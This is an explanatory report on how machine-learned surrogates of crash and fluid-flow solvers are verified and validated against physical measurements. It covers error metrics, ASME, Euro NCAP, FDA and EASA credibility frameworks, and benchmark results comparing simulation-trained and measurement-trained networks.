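# Validating machine-learned surrogate models against experiments in safety-critical engineering

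## What a learned surrogate is and how models are checked against experiments

A learned surrogate is a machine-learning model that predicts the result of a physical simulation or experiment in a fraction of the time the original would take. Car makers use surrogates to predict how a body shell crushes, aerodynamicists to predict lift and drag, and injury researchers to predict how far brain tissue stretches in a blow to the head. With a surrogate that takes a few seconds instead of a simulation that runs overnight, an engineer can look at thousands of designs in a week rather than a handful. Engineers need physical tests to check whether the predictions are right, because comparing them with the results of other software is not enough.

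### What a solver does

Most surrogates imitate a solver, which is a conventional simulation program. A crash solver uses the finite-element method, which divides the car into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, that meet at points called nodes. The solver works out the force on every node from the stretching and bending of the elements around it and from any contact between parts. It divides each force by the node's mass to get the acceleration, calculates where the node will be a short time later, and then repeats the process. Solvers for air flow instead divide the space around a wing into cells and balance the mass and momentum that pass between them.

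The steps in a crash calculation have to be very short. If a step lasts longer than a stress wave takes to cross the smallest element, the calculation becomes unstable and the computed motion grows without limit. Rodriguez Soler and Marti give a typical example in *The Stable Time Increment*. Waves travel through steel at around 5,000 metres per second, so elements 5 mm across allow a step of about one microsecond, and an event lasting a tenth of a second needs 100,000 steps. Halving the element size in a sheet-metal body quadruples the number of elements and doubles the number of steps, which makes roughly eight times the work. A single full-vehicle run can take more than 15 hours on a 16-processor cluster, according to *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025), a study by NVIDIA and General Motors.

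### How engineers train a surrogate

A surrogate replaces most of the mechanics with a pattern fitted to the solver's results. Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, built several for the car maker SEAT. They simulated a side impact in which the car hits a rigid pole, 254 mm thick, at 33 km/h. They varied eight inputs, including the position of the pole and the thickness and shape of the sill (the beam under the doors), and ran the solver on 200 combinations spread across the allowed ranges. They trained the surrogates on 150 of those runs, tuned them on 25 and kept the last 25 for a final test.

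The neural network takes the positions and velocities of about 280,000 nodes and predicts their accelerations. A simple update turns those into positions 5 ms later, which become the input to the next step. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the squared distance between its positions and the solver's, averaged over nodes and time steps. The trained network covers the 70 ms of the crash in 15 steps and takes seconds, whereas a solver moving a microsecond at a time would need 70,000 steps. But someone must first run the solver 200 times to produce the training data. Nabian and colleagues describe this as a large amount of computation up front, spread over an almost unlimited number of predictions that each take little computation. They rate such models as inflexible because new physics, or designs unlike the training data, call for further training on new data.

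Both groups call solver output "ground truth", a convention that a reader can easily mistake for a statement about real cars. The pole-impact simulations, for instance, leave out tearing of the metal, so a surrogate that reproduced them perfectly would never show a torn sill.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks a model's predictions against physical measurements for a stated use.

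The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) divides verification into code verification and solution verification. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) describes code verification as running the program on a problem with a known answer and confirming that the error shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one calculation, usually by repeating it on finer meshes. Neither requires physical experiments, and a program can pass both even if its equations describe the physical system poorly.

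Validation needs measurements from the situations the model will face. ASME gives the example of a traffic model, which planners should validate on rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning, if they mean to use it for rush hour. The range of inputs for which there is evidence that a model is accurate is its domain of applicability. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) points out that people build models largely to predict cases they cannot test. The validation data may therefore not represent the cases that matter most, and no procedure removes this problem.

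"Validation" has a different meaning in machine learning, where a "validation set" is data held back to tune a model. In the SEAT study, the 25 validation runs and the 25 test runs were all solver runs, so the test measured how well the surrogate reproduces the solver's results on designs outside the training set. Jakeman and colleagues class this kind of held-out test as solution verification, and they consider it insufficient even for that, because a single score does not show how the error would change with more training data or a larger network. Engineers can answer the equivalent question for a solver by refining the mesh, but most neural networks have no known convergence rate to compare with.

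| Check | Reference data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | A known exact solution | Mistakes in the program |
| Solution verification of a solver | The same case on finer meshes | Numerical error in one calculation |
| Held-out test of a surrogate | Solver runs outside the training set | Surrogate minus solver |
| Validation | Physical measurements | Prediction minus measurement |

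### How a test becomes a score

A crash prediction contains millions of numbers, which published results reduce to one or two. In the formulas below, $p_i$ is a predicted value, $r_i$ the matching reference value, $\bar r$ the mean of the reference values, and $n$ the number of comparisons. The reference values may be solver output or measurements. The formulas are the same for both, so a score means little unless its author states which was used.

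- Mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |p_i - r_i|$, averages the size of the miss over all $n$ comparisons, with every millimetre counting equally.
- Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2}$, averages the squared misses over the same comparisons before taking the root, so large misses count for more.
- R², $1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$, sets the squared misses, summed over all comparisons, against the spread of the reference values; a perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.
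- Relative L2 error, $\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2} \,/\, \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, sums over every comparison too, and expresses the total miss as a fraction of the total size of the reference values.

Four predictions that are off by 1, 1, 1 and 9 mm have a mean absolute error of 3 mm and an RMSE of about 4.6 mm. Neither number shows the location or direction of the 9 mm error, so a good average can hide a dangerous local error.

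An error figure also depends on what it is averaged over. Curtosi and colleagues report an RMSE of 3.20 mm against the solver for their best model, averaged over nodes, then over 15 time steps, then over 25 simulated cars. At the last time step alone, the error is 5.95 mm, or 1.37% of the displacement in the solver runs, which implies a typical displacement of about 430 mm. Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) weight each cell by its volume in *AeroZoo*, a collection of 3,815 solver-computed flows for training and testing surrogates. They also report a separate score for the region near the body, because a large volume of undisturbed fluid dilutes the overall score.

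### The chain from surrogate to reality

The distance between a surrogate's prediction and what really happens splits into two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − solver) + (solver − reality)

This identity holds for any model. A held-out test on solver runs measures the first bracketed term and gives no information about the second.

Suppose a real side impact leaves 300 mm of space beside the occupant and the solver predicts 320 mm, which is 20 mm too much. If a surrogate predicts 330 mm, its 10 mm error relative to the solver adds to the solver's own error, and the total is 30 mm too much. A second surrogate that predicts 305 mm does worse on the held-out test because it is 15 mm below the solver, but it is only 5 mm above the real value. This cancellation can't be relied on in the next design, because the two errors have different causes.

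The identity holds exactly for signed errors in a single quantity. For RMSE, the error against reality is at most the sum of the two parts and at least the difference between them. If the SEAT solver had an RMSE of 20 mm against a real crash (a number invented for illustration), a surrogate with an RMSE of 3.2 mm against the solver would have an RMSE between 16.8 and 23.2 mm against the real crash, and matching the solver more closely would do little to reduce it.

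A solver's results can differ from reality because the equations are wrong or incomplete, the mesh is too coarse, or the inputs, such as the strength of the steel, differ from those of the real object. When Sharpe and colleagues refined their solver's mesh by a factor of 1.5 in nine cases, mean velocity shifted by 1.4% of the inlet speed, which somewhat understates the full numerical error. Their best surrogate's mean velocity differed from the solver's by about 8% on problems like its training data, and the error grew by a factor of 3.8 to 8.4 on unfamiliar types of enclosure or inlet layout. They did not measure how far the solver's equations depart from a real flow. They argue that this error will limit surrogates only when the surrogates' own errors are about as small, which is reasonable for the very broad range of flows in their collection. A surrogate for one well-covered family of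 designs may already have errors that small.

### Judging a prediction against a measurement

Measurements have errors too, so "reality" in the identity is something nobody observes directly. The rule that fluid dynamicists use to deal with this comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. It starts from the comparison error

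$E = S - D$

where $S$ is the simulation result and $D$ the experimental data. The chair of the committee behind it, Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, breaks this down as

$E = \delta_{model} + (\delta_{input} + \delta_{num} - \delta_D)$

The term $\delta_{model}$ is the error that comes from the model's assumptions, which is what the engineer wants to know. The others are errors from uncertain inputs, from the numerical solution and from the measurement. Their actual values are unknown, but an engineer can estimate a range for each, its uncertainty $u$. Combining the three gives the validation uncertainty:

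$u_{val} = \sqrt{u_{num}^2 + u_{input}^2 + u_D^2}$

If $|E|$ is much larger than $u_{val}$, the model error is probably about equal to $E$. If $|E|$ is no larger than $u_{val}$, the model error is probably too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the comparison.

If the solver predicts 320 mm, as before, and a crash test measures 305 mm, then $E$ = 15 mm. With uncertainties of 3 mm (numerical), 4 mm (input) and 12 mm (experimental), $u_{val}$ is 13 mm. If the errors are normally distributed, as the standard's worked example assumes, the model error lies within $E \pm 2u_{val}$ with 95% probability, which here is between −11 and +41 mm. The solver might therefore understate the occupant's space slightly or overstate it by a dangerous amount.

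A small $E$ relative to $u_{val}$ therefore does not by itself validate a model, because a less precise experiment raises $u_{val}$ and lowers the ratio. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) reports a ratio of 0.71 for one comparison of how fast a jet spreads, but calls the result ambiguous because too little simulation data had inflated the numerical uncertainty. ASME (2026) describes the rule as applying to one variable at one validation point, with a supplement, VVUQ 20.1, for combining many.

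*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) applies the rule to a surrogate that predicts the lift and drag coefficients of a standard wing section, the NACA 0012, from the angle of the wing and the Reynolds number, a ratio that combines speed, size and viscosity. In cross-validation against solver output, the RMSE was about 0.0006 for lift and 0.0002 for drag. Repeat measurements in the wind tunnel differed by up to 0.004 and 0.0002, so by comparison the surrogate reproduced the solver almost perfectly.

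The surrogate was much less accurate against the wind-tunnel data. Its errors stayed below 20% over most of the range and exceeded that mainly for lift near zero angle, where lift is tiny. They closely followed the solver's errors from angle to angle, so most of the error came from the solver. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the measurement than the solver was, a real example of the cancellation described above.

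Kirsch and colleagues added a fourth term to the validation uncertainty for the surrogate itself, based on the gap between the average and largest predictions at each angle over 100 runs of the model. The error still mostly exceeded the validation uncertainty, and they concluded that it was real. However, they did not estimate input uncertainty, which they say could be significant, and scatter between runs does not reveal an error that every run shares.

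### The number a decision depends on

A simulation of a shelf bracket gives the stress at every point in the metal, but the manufacturer cares about one figure, the load at which the bracket fails. This figure is called the quantity of interest. If the bracket fails at 50 kg and the model predicts 60 kg, the error is non-conservative, meaning it makes the design look safer than it is. A prediction of 40 kg is wrong by the same amount, but it would lead to some wasted steel instead.

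Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is dangerous depends on the quantity. Overestimating strength or remaining space is non-conservative, and so is underestimating peak deceleration or the stretching of brain tissue. Curtosi and colleagues compute the remaining distance between the pillar beside the occupant and the tunnel along the middle of the floor. They flag positive errors as potentially non-conservative, though they measure those errors against the solver, not a crashed car. Ordinary training with squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Jakeman and colleagues suggest asymmetric training objectives where large events matter most.

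How much error the bracket maker can tolerate depends on the context of use, meaning the decision the model will inform and how much weight its prediction carries there. Suppose the model only ranks ten bracket shapes, and the best two are then tested on a loading rig. A 10 kg error might do no harm if it is similar for every shape. If the manufacturer prints the predicted load on the box without testing any brackets, the same error can cause a shelf to collapse.

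## Three views on when a surrogate may support a safety decision

Engineers disagree about how much checking a surrogate needs before its predictions may influence a safety decision. Car makers and the companies that build surrogates mostly hold that a close match with a validated solver is enough to guide design, because slower simulations and physical tests still follow. Specialists in simulation credibility, whose methods medical regulators have adopted, treat a surrogate like any other model, which can be trusted if it passes an assessment whose rigor matches the risk of the decision. A more cautious view, from safety engineering, is that a developer's own tests cannot support a safety claim, and that a surrogate should be used only to screen designs until independent evidence exists.

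### Steering design, with tests to follow

The argument for using surrogates in design starts with limited computing time. BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests every week, and each takes hours (BMW Group, 2026). Mistral, a French AI company that works with BMW and has announced a crash surrogate, wants engineers to try many more variants early in a project, then run detailed simulations and physical tests on the most promising. Mistral calls physical crash tests "the final reference". BMW describes AI as a copilot for its engineers, not a replacement.

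On this argument, a wrong prediction does little harm. If the surrogate rates a weak sill as strong, the solver run that follows exposes the mistake and the team loses a day. Nobody drives a car that only the surrogate has judged safe. The surrogate may also make cars safer, since a team that can run the solver only 50 times might otherwise miss the sill that protects people best.

One weakness is that a search for the best design tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate sills all protect the occupant equally well, and the surrogate's errors in remaining space scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 16 mm too high on average, because the largest of 1,000 errors lies around 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Real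 candidates differ, which shrinks the effect, but the prediction for the selected design still tends to be non-conservative even if the surrogate has no overall bias. Engineers therefore still need to run the detailed simulation of that design, and neither Mistral nor BMW suggests otherwise.

A harder problem is that the follow-up tests cover few situations. A car maker destroys prototypes in a handful of standard impacts, whereas real crashes happen at any angle and to people of every size. In crashes that nobody tests physically, the solver is the last check. The argument for using surrogates to steer design therefore depends on how accurate the solver is, and rating bodies and regulators have begun to decide how far they trust solvers.

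### Virtual tests that already count

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars star ratings, first used simulations in 2009 to assess pedestrian protection. In 2026 it began to award points for how well cars protect their occupants in simulated tests. Simulations let it cover more speeds and body sizes without more physical tests.

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), the manufacturer simulates a list of crashes and submits the results at least two weeks before the physical tests. It then runs two of the same crashes on a sled, which accelerates a body shell fitted with seats, belts, airbags and dummies as a crash would, but without crushing the structure. Euro NCAP compares the two sets of results without needing access to the manufacturer's model. The manufacturer must use the same vehicle model, with the same materials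 and contact settings, for every crash on the list. If the comparison fails, Euro NCAP may allow the manufacturer to rerun the simulation, adjusting only the dummy's position, the seat's initial deflection, the belt's position and the sled's acceleration to match the laboratory tests.

The simulation has to pass two checks. Euro NCAP scores the agreement between simulated and measured curves on a scale from 0 to 1, and listed sensors, such as those in the dummy's head and chest, must score above 0.5. Wherever an injury measure reaches at least half its limit in the sled test, the simulated value must differ from the measured value by less than 30% of that limit.

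The second margin is wide. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* (2026), an average-sized male dummy's chest compression in a 50 km/h crash scores full marks below 20 mm and none from 42 mm upwards. If the sled test measures 34 mm, a simulation that predicts 22 mm passes, because the 12 mm gap is under 30% of 42 mm, or 12.6 mm. That simulation is badly non-conservative, but the check treats it the same as one that predicts 46 mm.

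Euro NCAP reduces the harm a wrong model can do by capping the points that virtual tests contribute. They supply 5 of the 40 points for frontal impact, and a manufacturer whose simulations fail the comparison with physical tests can score only on its sled tests. Virtual tests count for more in far-side crashes, where the impact comes from the side opposite the driver. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026) assigns them 8 of 35 points. The manufacturer simulates eight far-side cases and Euro NCAP picks two at random for sled tests, so the manufacturer cannot easily tune its model to the cases that will be checked. For frontal impact, the manufacturer knows the two cases in advance.

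Klug, Ressi and colleagues, in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, describe the pilot studies behind the frontal procedure. Two car makers supplied solver predictions, and laboratories in Germany and the Netherlands ran the sled tests. Scores for the head and chest accelerometers stayed above 0.5, and three pilots in China gave similar results. Predictions for the lower legs were poor in all the pilots. One of the European simulations greatly overestimated an injury measure for the lower shin, and the other greatly underestimated it in the only case where the measured value exceeded half its limit. The researchers could not tell how much of the error came from test scatter, the dummy model or the footwell model, and Euro NCAP left lower legs out of virtual scoring. The researchers expect random selection for frontal cases by 2029.

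National approval authorities have moved in the same direction. Before a car can go on sale, its maker must show the authorities that it meets legal requirements, a process called homologation. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), the German Federal Motor Transport Authority now recognises BMW's simulations as equivalent to certain physical crash tests. BMW does not name these tests, so the scope of the approval is hard to judge. The inspection company TÜV SÜD had to audit the method first. BMW had been comparing its simulations with physical tests for about twenty years, and it ran around 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series.

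Both decisions concern solvers. BMW's method takes about 30 hours on some 300 processors, and the company's account of it doesn't mention a learned model. Euro NCAP's quality checks only make sense for a finite-element program, because they limit two quantities that a neural network predicting positions directly doesn't have. The mass that engineers add to small elements to allow longer time steps must stay under 5% of the model's total mass. Hourglass energy, which a solver uses to suppress a false zigzag distortion of its elements, must stay under 10% of the peak internal energy.

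Euro NCAP treats the manufacturer's model as a black box, so it could still compare a surrogate's submitted predictions with sled tests. However, two successful comparisons would be weaker evidence for a surrogate than for a solver. A solver applies the same equations of motion and material data to every crash on the list, which gives some reason to expect that a model that succeeds in two will be reasonable in the others. A surrogate has only the pattern it learned, so a good result with a large dummy at 50 km/h gives less reason to expect one with a small dummy at 56 km/h.

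### Trust in proportion to risk

Specialists in credibility assessment would answer that Euro NCAP has the right structure and only needs to match the evidence to the model and the decision. The best-known scheme for this is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40, a standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

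An engineer who follows V&V 40 begins with the question of interest, for example whether a knee implant will survive years of walking, and then defines the model's context of use. The engineer next rates the model's risk, which depends on model influence (the weight of the prediction relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm that would follow from a wrong decision). The engineer then sets goals for a list of credibility factors, with stricter goals for higher risk. These factors include software quality, numerical error, the number of specimens in the validation experiment, and the similarity between that experiment and the intended use. Methods for comparing a prediction with a measurement range from looking at the two curves side by side, the least demanding, to accounting for uncertainty in both. Finally, the engineer gathers the evidence, judges whether the model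 is credible enough for its context of use, and documents the result.

ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) applies the scheme to a tibial tray, the metal plate that caps the shinbone in an artificial knee. The manufacturer uses a model to find the worst-case tray size for fatigue testing. The physical test still determines whether that size is strong enough, which limits the model's influence. But if the model identifies the wrong size, a weaker tray can go on sale untested. Screening can therefore affect safety when a model is used to choose what to test, as when a car maker uses a surrogate to choose impact positions.

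The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The FDA recognises several kinds of evidence besides laboratory validation, including results from animals or patients and the plausibility of the model's assumptions. It treats calibration, the model's fit to the data used to adjust it, as separate from validation. *Computational Modeling and Simulation (CM&S) for Medical Devices*, from MDIC, an American consortium of regulators and manufacturers, reports that the FDA and industry took a spinal screw system through the V&V 40 process in a mock submission.

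The FDA's 2023 guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. For example, it covers a solver for stress in a knee implant but not a neural network trained on that solver.

The FDA has proposed a similar process for AI, but only for drugs and biological products, in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It consists of seven steps:

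1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model's risk from its influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish the credibility of the model's output.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates the third step with a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model's risk is high if it alone is used to decide which patients in a trial don't need monitoring in hospital. The risk is lower for a model that checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. The fourth step includes a test on data independent of the data used in development. If the model is inadequate at the seventh step, the developer can collect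 more evidence, add safeguards, change the model or narrow its use. The developer can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence, which is how advocates of design by surrogate already justify their practice.

*FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (C&M Health Law, 2025) describes the proposal as consistent with how the FDA was already reviewing drug applications with AI components. The proposal has been slow to become final. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

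Aviation regulators apply a stricter rule to conventional analysis. CS-25, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specification for certifying large aeroplanes, allows a manufacturer to prove a structure's strength by analysis instead of tests only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. A surrogate for a new type of wing would have no such record.

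EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions in which a system should work and to show that their data cover those conditions. Developers must also keep training and test data separate, estimate how well the system will perform on new data, and monitor it in service. The paper deals mainly with systems that assist or work alongside people in aviation, such as a pilot's landing aid, so it offers principles for surrogates more than a route to approval.

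| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Physics-based models of medical devices | 2018 edition, still current in June 2026 |
| FDA guidance on computational modelling | Physics-based and mechanistic models in device submissions | Final since November 2023 |
| FDA guidance on AI credibility | AI that supports decisions on drugs and biological products | Issued January 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |
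| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation systems | Second issue, March 2024; EASA opened consultation on a formal proposal in November 2025 |
| Euro NCAP virtual testing protocol | Finite-element simulations of sled tests | In use since January 2026 |

None of these documents was written for a surrogate that imitates a crash or airflow solver. Engineers who want to apply the method to one have to extend it themselves, as Kirsch and colleagues did in their wing-section study. The method's main attraction is that it neither bans surrogates nor approves them wholesale. Its main weakness is that V&V 40 sets no universal accuracy threshold. The developer proposes the goals and usually gathers the evidence, so the result depends heavily on an outside reviewer with the time and knowledge to object.

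### Independent evidence first

The cautious position starts from that weakness and draws much of its technical support from *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering. The report is mainly about learned components inside machines, such as the vision system of a self-driving car, but several of the problems it describes also apply to surrogates.

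The committee argues that data are in effect a learned component's specification. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the right answer for a case between two training examples lies between their answers. Crash structures can violate this assumption. A slightly thicker steel beam may buckle sideways instead of folding neatly, so the space left for the occupant changes abruptly between two similar designs.

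Training on simulations adds what the committee calls sim-to-real shift, a mismatch between the simulated training data and the conditions a system meets in service. The committee also warns that learning methods tend to reach a low overall error by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones, which are often the severe ones in safety work. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software meets its specification, but the committee finds that such proofs do not scale to large neural networks, which leaves testing as the main source of assurance.

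Ordinary tests don't measure the right thing either. The National Academies committee wants benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios, assign a severity of harm to each, and require low risk over a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. An invented example shows how this differs from measuring average error. Suppose 99% of impacts are ordinary and 1% are severe, and a dangerous misprediction causes 1 unit of harm in an ordinary impact and 500 in a severe one. If the surrogate makes such an error in 1% of ordinary impacts and 10% of severe ones, its overall error rate is about 1.1%, but severe impacts account for 98% of the expected harm. If severe impacts become twice as common, the error rate rises only to about 1.2%, but the expected harm roughly doubles.

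The rule that independent evidence must come first goes further than these findings. The strongest argument for it is that the developer makes most of the choices that determine a test result, including which designs to simulate, how to split the runs and which score to publish. These choices can skew the result even when the developer acts in good faith, and a held-out test on the developer's own solver cannot reveal that solver's flaws. Euro NCAP's procedure requires predictions before tests and, for far-side crashes, random selection, which suggests that outsiders already want protection from such choices even for solvers that have been used for decades. That protection is incomplete because the manufacturer supplies the sled data.

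The obvious objection to a strict rule is that it could delay useful tools for years and leave engineers with fewer simulated designs and perhaps worse cars. Independent measurements are scarce, and the committee itself notes that few public data sets exist for safety-critical machine learning. The cautious camp can reply that it permits screening in the meantime, which is all that Mistral and BMW ask for at present. That reply is sound as long as engineers still run a full set of tests, whatever the surrogate suggests. It is weaker if the surrogate also chooses the worst case to test, as in the tibial tray example.

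### Where the views part

The three positions allow much the same uses of a surrogate in day-to-day design work. They differ on whether a surrogate can replace a simulation or a physical test, and that disagreement depends on four questions of fact.

If the solver is accurate enough to substitute for experiments, testing the surrogate on held-out solver runs is nearly as good as validation, and the car makers' argument needs little more support. The Euro NCAP pilots suggest that a solver's accuracy can vary within a single simulated crash, since the same runs predicted the head's response reasonably well and the lower leg's poorly. A credibility assessor would therefore want evidence for each quantity of interest, and a cautious engineer would want it from a laboratory that did not build the model.

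The parties also disagree about whether an average score can reveal a local error. A developer who only ranks designs may reasonably accept an average, but an engineer who has to know whether a pillar will reach the driver's ribs needs the error at that pillar when it comes closest to them.

The views also differ on whether a surrogate's accuracy carries over to new test sites and more severe events. Supporters of surrogates expect wider training data to help, and Mistral reports that its model learns crash physics across vehicles. Under V&V 40, engineers assess the distance between the validation tests and the intended use in each case. The cautious view is that a surrogate has no established accuracy outside its domain of applicability, and severe events have the fewest measurements.

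Finally, engineers would need less evidence in advance if they could catch the remaining errors during use, for instance by having the surrogate flag designs unlike those it was trained on and pass them to the solver. The National Academies committee doubts that such flags can catch every such design. A network learns to represent only the features that its training task required, so it may not flag a new design that differs in some other feature.

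## Whether agreement with a simulator means agreement with reality

Car makers that use surrogates to guide design assume that their solver is close to reality. If it is, a surrogate that matches the solver will also roughly match a physical test. Checking this assumption with crash tests is expensive because each one destroys a car. A laboratory can run water past a cylinder at ninety speeds and simulate every run, so the clearest evidence comes from fluid flow and combustion. In one large comparison, surrogates trained only on solver output had about twice the error of surrogates trained on measurements when predicting real water flows.

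### Training on simulations and testing on measurements

*RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs 368 laboratory experiments with 368 simulations of the same conditions. Four of its five systems are water flows: past a fixed cylinder, a cylinder that a motor moves from side to side, two cylinders with the rear one free to vibrate, and a tapered hydrofoil. The fifth is a swirling flame of methane, ammonia and air.

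To measure the water's velocity, the team added glass spheres a hundredth of a millimetre across, lit a thin slice of the flow with a laser, and photographed it 400 or 500 times a second. Software then calculated the velocity from how far the spheres moved between photographs. For the flame, a camera recorded the ultraviolet light from hydroxyl radicals, short-lived molecules that mark where fuel is burning.

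A surrogate in this benchmark receives a short sequence of frames and predicts the frames that follow. Hu and colleagues trained ten neural networks in three ways: on solver runs only, on measurements only, and on solver runs and then measurements (fine-tuning). They tested all of them on measurements from operating conditions outside the measured training set. The table gives the relative L2 errors of a U-Net, one of the more accurate networks.

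| System | Solver runs only | Measurements only | Solver runs, then measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 21.7% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Cylinder moved by a motor | 13.6% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Freely vibrating cylinder | 15.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hydrofoil | 7.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Flame | 72.9% | 54.9% | 54.0% |

Training on measurements instead of solver runs lowered the error for every network and system, by between 9% and 79%. For the fixed cylinder, the average error of the ten networks was 24% after training on solver runs, 11% after training on measurements and 10% after training on both.

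The solver is a more likely cause of the gap than camera noise or unfamiliar conditions. For the cylinders, it worked in two dimensions, but the wake behind a real cylinder at these speeds is three-dimensional. Hu and colleagues added noise to the simulated data before training, so camera noise is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Unfamiliar conditions do not explain it, because the simulations used the same flow speeds, angles and fuel mixtures as the experiments.

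A car maker's crash solver, refined against physical tests for decades, may be much closer to reality than this solver, so the size of the gap does not generalize to other fields. But testing the surrogate on held-out solver runs would not have detected any of this gap.

In the benchmark, training first on solver runs also usually let the networks reach a given accuracy in fewer training steps. It lowered the average error on the hydrofoil from 2.6% to 2.1%, with smaller gains in the other water flows. Simulations were therefore useful as a first stage of training, but most of the accuracy came from the measurements.

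### Errors that remain after fine-tuning

The flame was by far the hardest system. The best fine-tuned network had a relative error of 53%, although it accounted for about 76% of the variation in the measured light. Hu and colleagues' solver tracked 38 chemical species and 184 reactions, but it did not calculate the light that the camera records. They had to train another network to convert the solver's output into that light, using paired simulations and measurements. Even the "solver runs only" result for the flame therefore depends on some measurements.

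A surrogate can also predict the wrong frequencies. Hu and colleagues summed each predicted field over space at every moment and compared the frequencies in the resulting signal with those in the measured one. On the hydrofoil, the U-Net's frequency error was about 205 after training on solver runs and 23 after training on measurements. For the flame it was 84 and 26, and fine-tuning lowered it only to 25. Frequency errors matter in an engine because pressure waves and heat release can reinforce each other until they damage the combustor.

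The team also split the errors of the fine-tuned networks into low, middle and high frequencies, counting variation over both space and time. Low frequencies describe large, slow patterns, and high frequencies describe small eddies and abrupt changes. These are the U-Net's errors against measurements, in thousandths:

| System | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
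| Fixed cylinder | 18.35 | 7.74 | 3.75 |
| Cylinder moved by a motor | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Freely vibrating cylinder | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Hydrofoil | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Flame | 2.57 | 2.79 | 2.01 |

For the fixed cylinder, the errors are mostly in the large, slow patterns. For the two systems with a moving cylinder, they are larger at middle and high frequencies than at low ones. These errors are absolute, and small eddies usually carry much less energy than large ones, so a similar absolute error at high frequencies is probably much larger relative to the eddies. The U-Net's overall error of 5.4% for the cylinder moved by a motor does not show this.

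Errors also grew when a network had to continue from its own predictions. For the fixed cylinder, the fine-tuned U-Net's error rose from 7.3% over one round of prediction to 11.1% over three. The error of another fine-tuned network, the Convolutional Neural Operator, rose from 10.1% to 21.1%.

The benchmark can check predictions only against what was measured, which is either two components of velocity in one slice of the water or the light from the flame. The measurements do not include pressure, so an engineer who needs the force on the cylinder has nothing to compare a prediction with. Hu and colleagues did not systematically test conditions far outside the training range, and they warn against using models trained on the benchmark in safety-critical settings without further validation.

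### An uncertainty budget for a surrogate

RealPDEBench measures the total error of a surrogate against experiments. The airfoil study by Kirsch and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University, tries to separate the surrogate's own error from the error it inherits. With their surrogate term, the V&V 20 validation uncertainty becomes:

$U_{val} = \sqrt{U_{num}^2 + U_{input}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{surr}^2}$

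The capital letters mean that each term is a range meant to contain the true error with 95% probability. The study estimated three of the four terms.

| Term | Method of estimation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, $U_{num}$ | Repeating the simulation on three meshes | Mostly below 0.01 for lift and 0.001 for drag |
| Input, $U_{input}$ | No estimate | Unknown |
| Experimental, $U_D$ | Repeat measurements in the wind tunnel | 0.004 for lift and 0.0002 for drag |
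| Surrogate, $U_{surr}$ | Largest minus average prediction over 100 runs | Nearly always below 10% of the average |

The numerical term comes from a formula called the grid convergence index:

$GCI = F_s \frac{|f_2 - f_1|}{r^p - 1}$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the results on the finest and next finest meshes, $r$ is the ratio between their cell sizes, and $p$ is the rate at which the result converges as the mesh gets finer, which the engineer estimates using a third, coarser mesh. $F_s$ is a safety factor, which Kirsch and colleagues set to 1.25 if the estimated rate was within 10% of the theoretical one, and to 3 otherwise.

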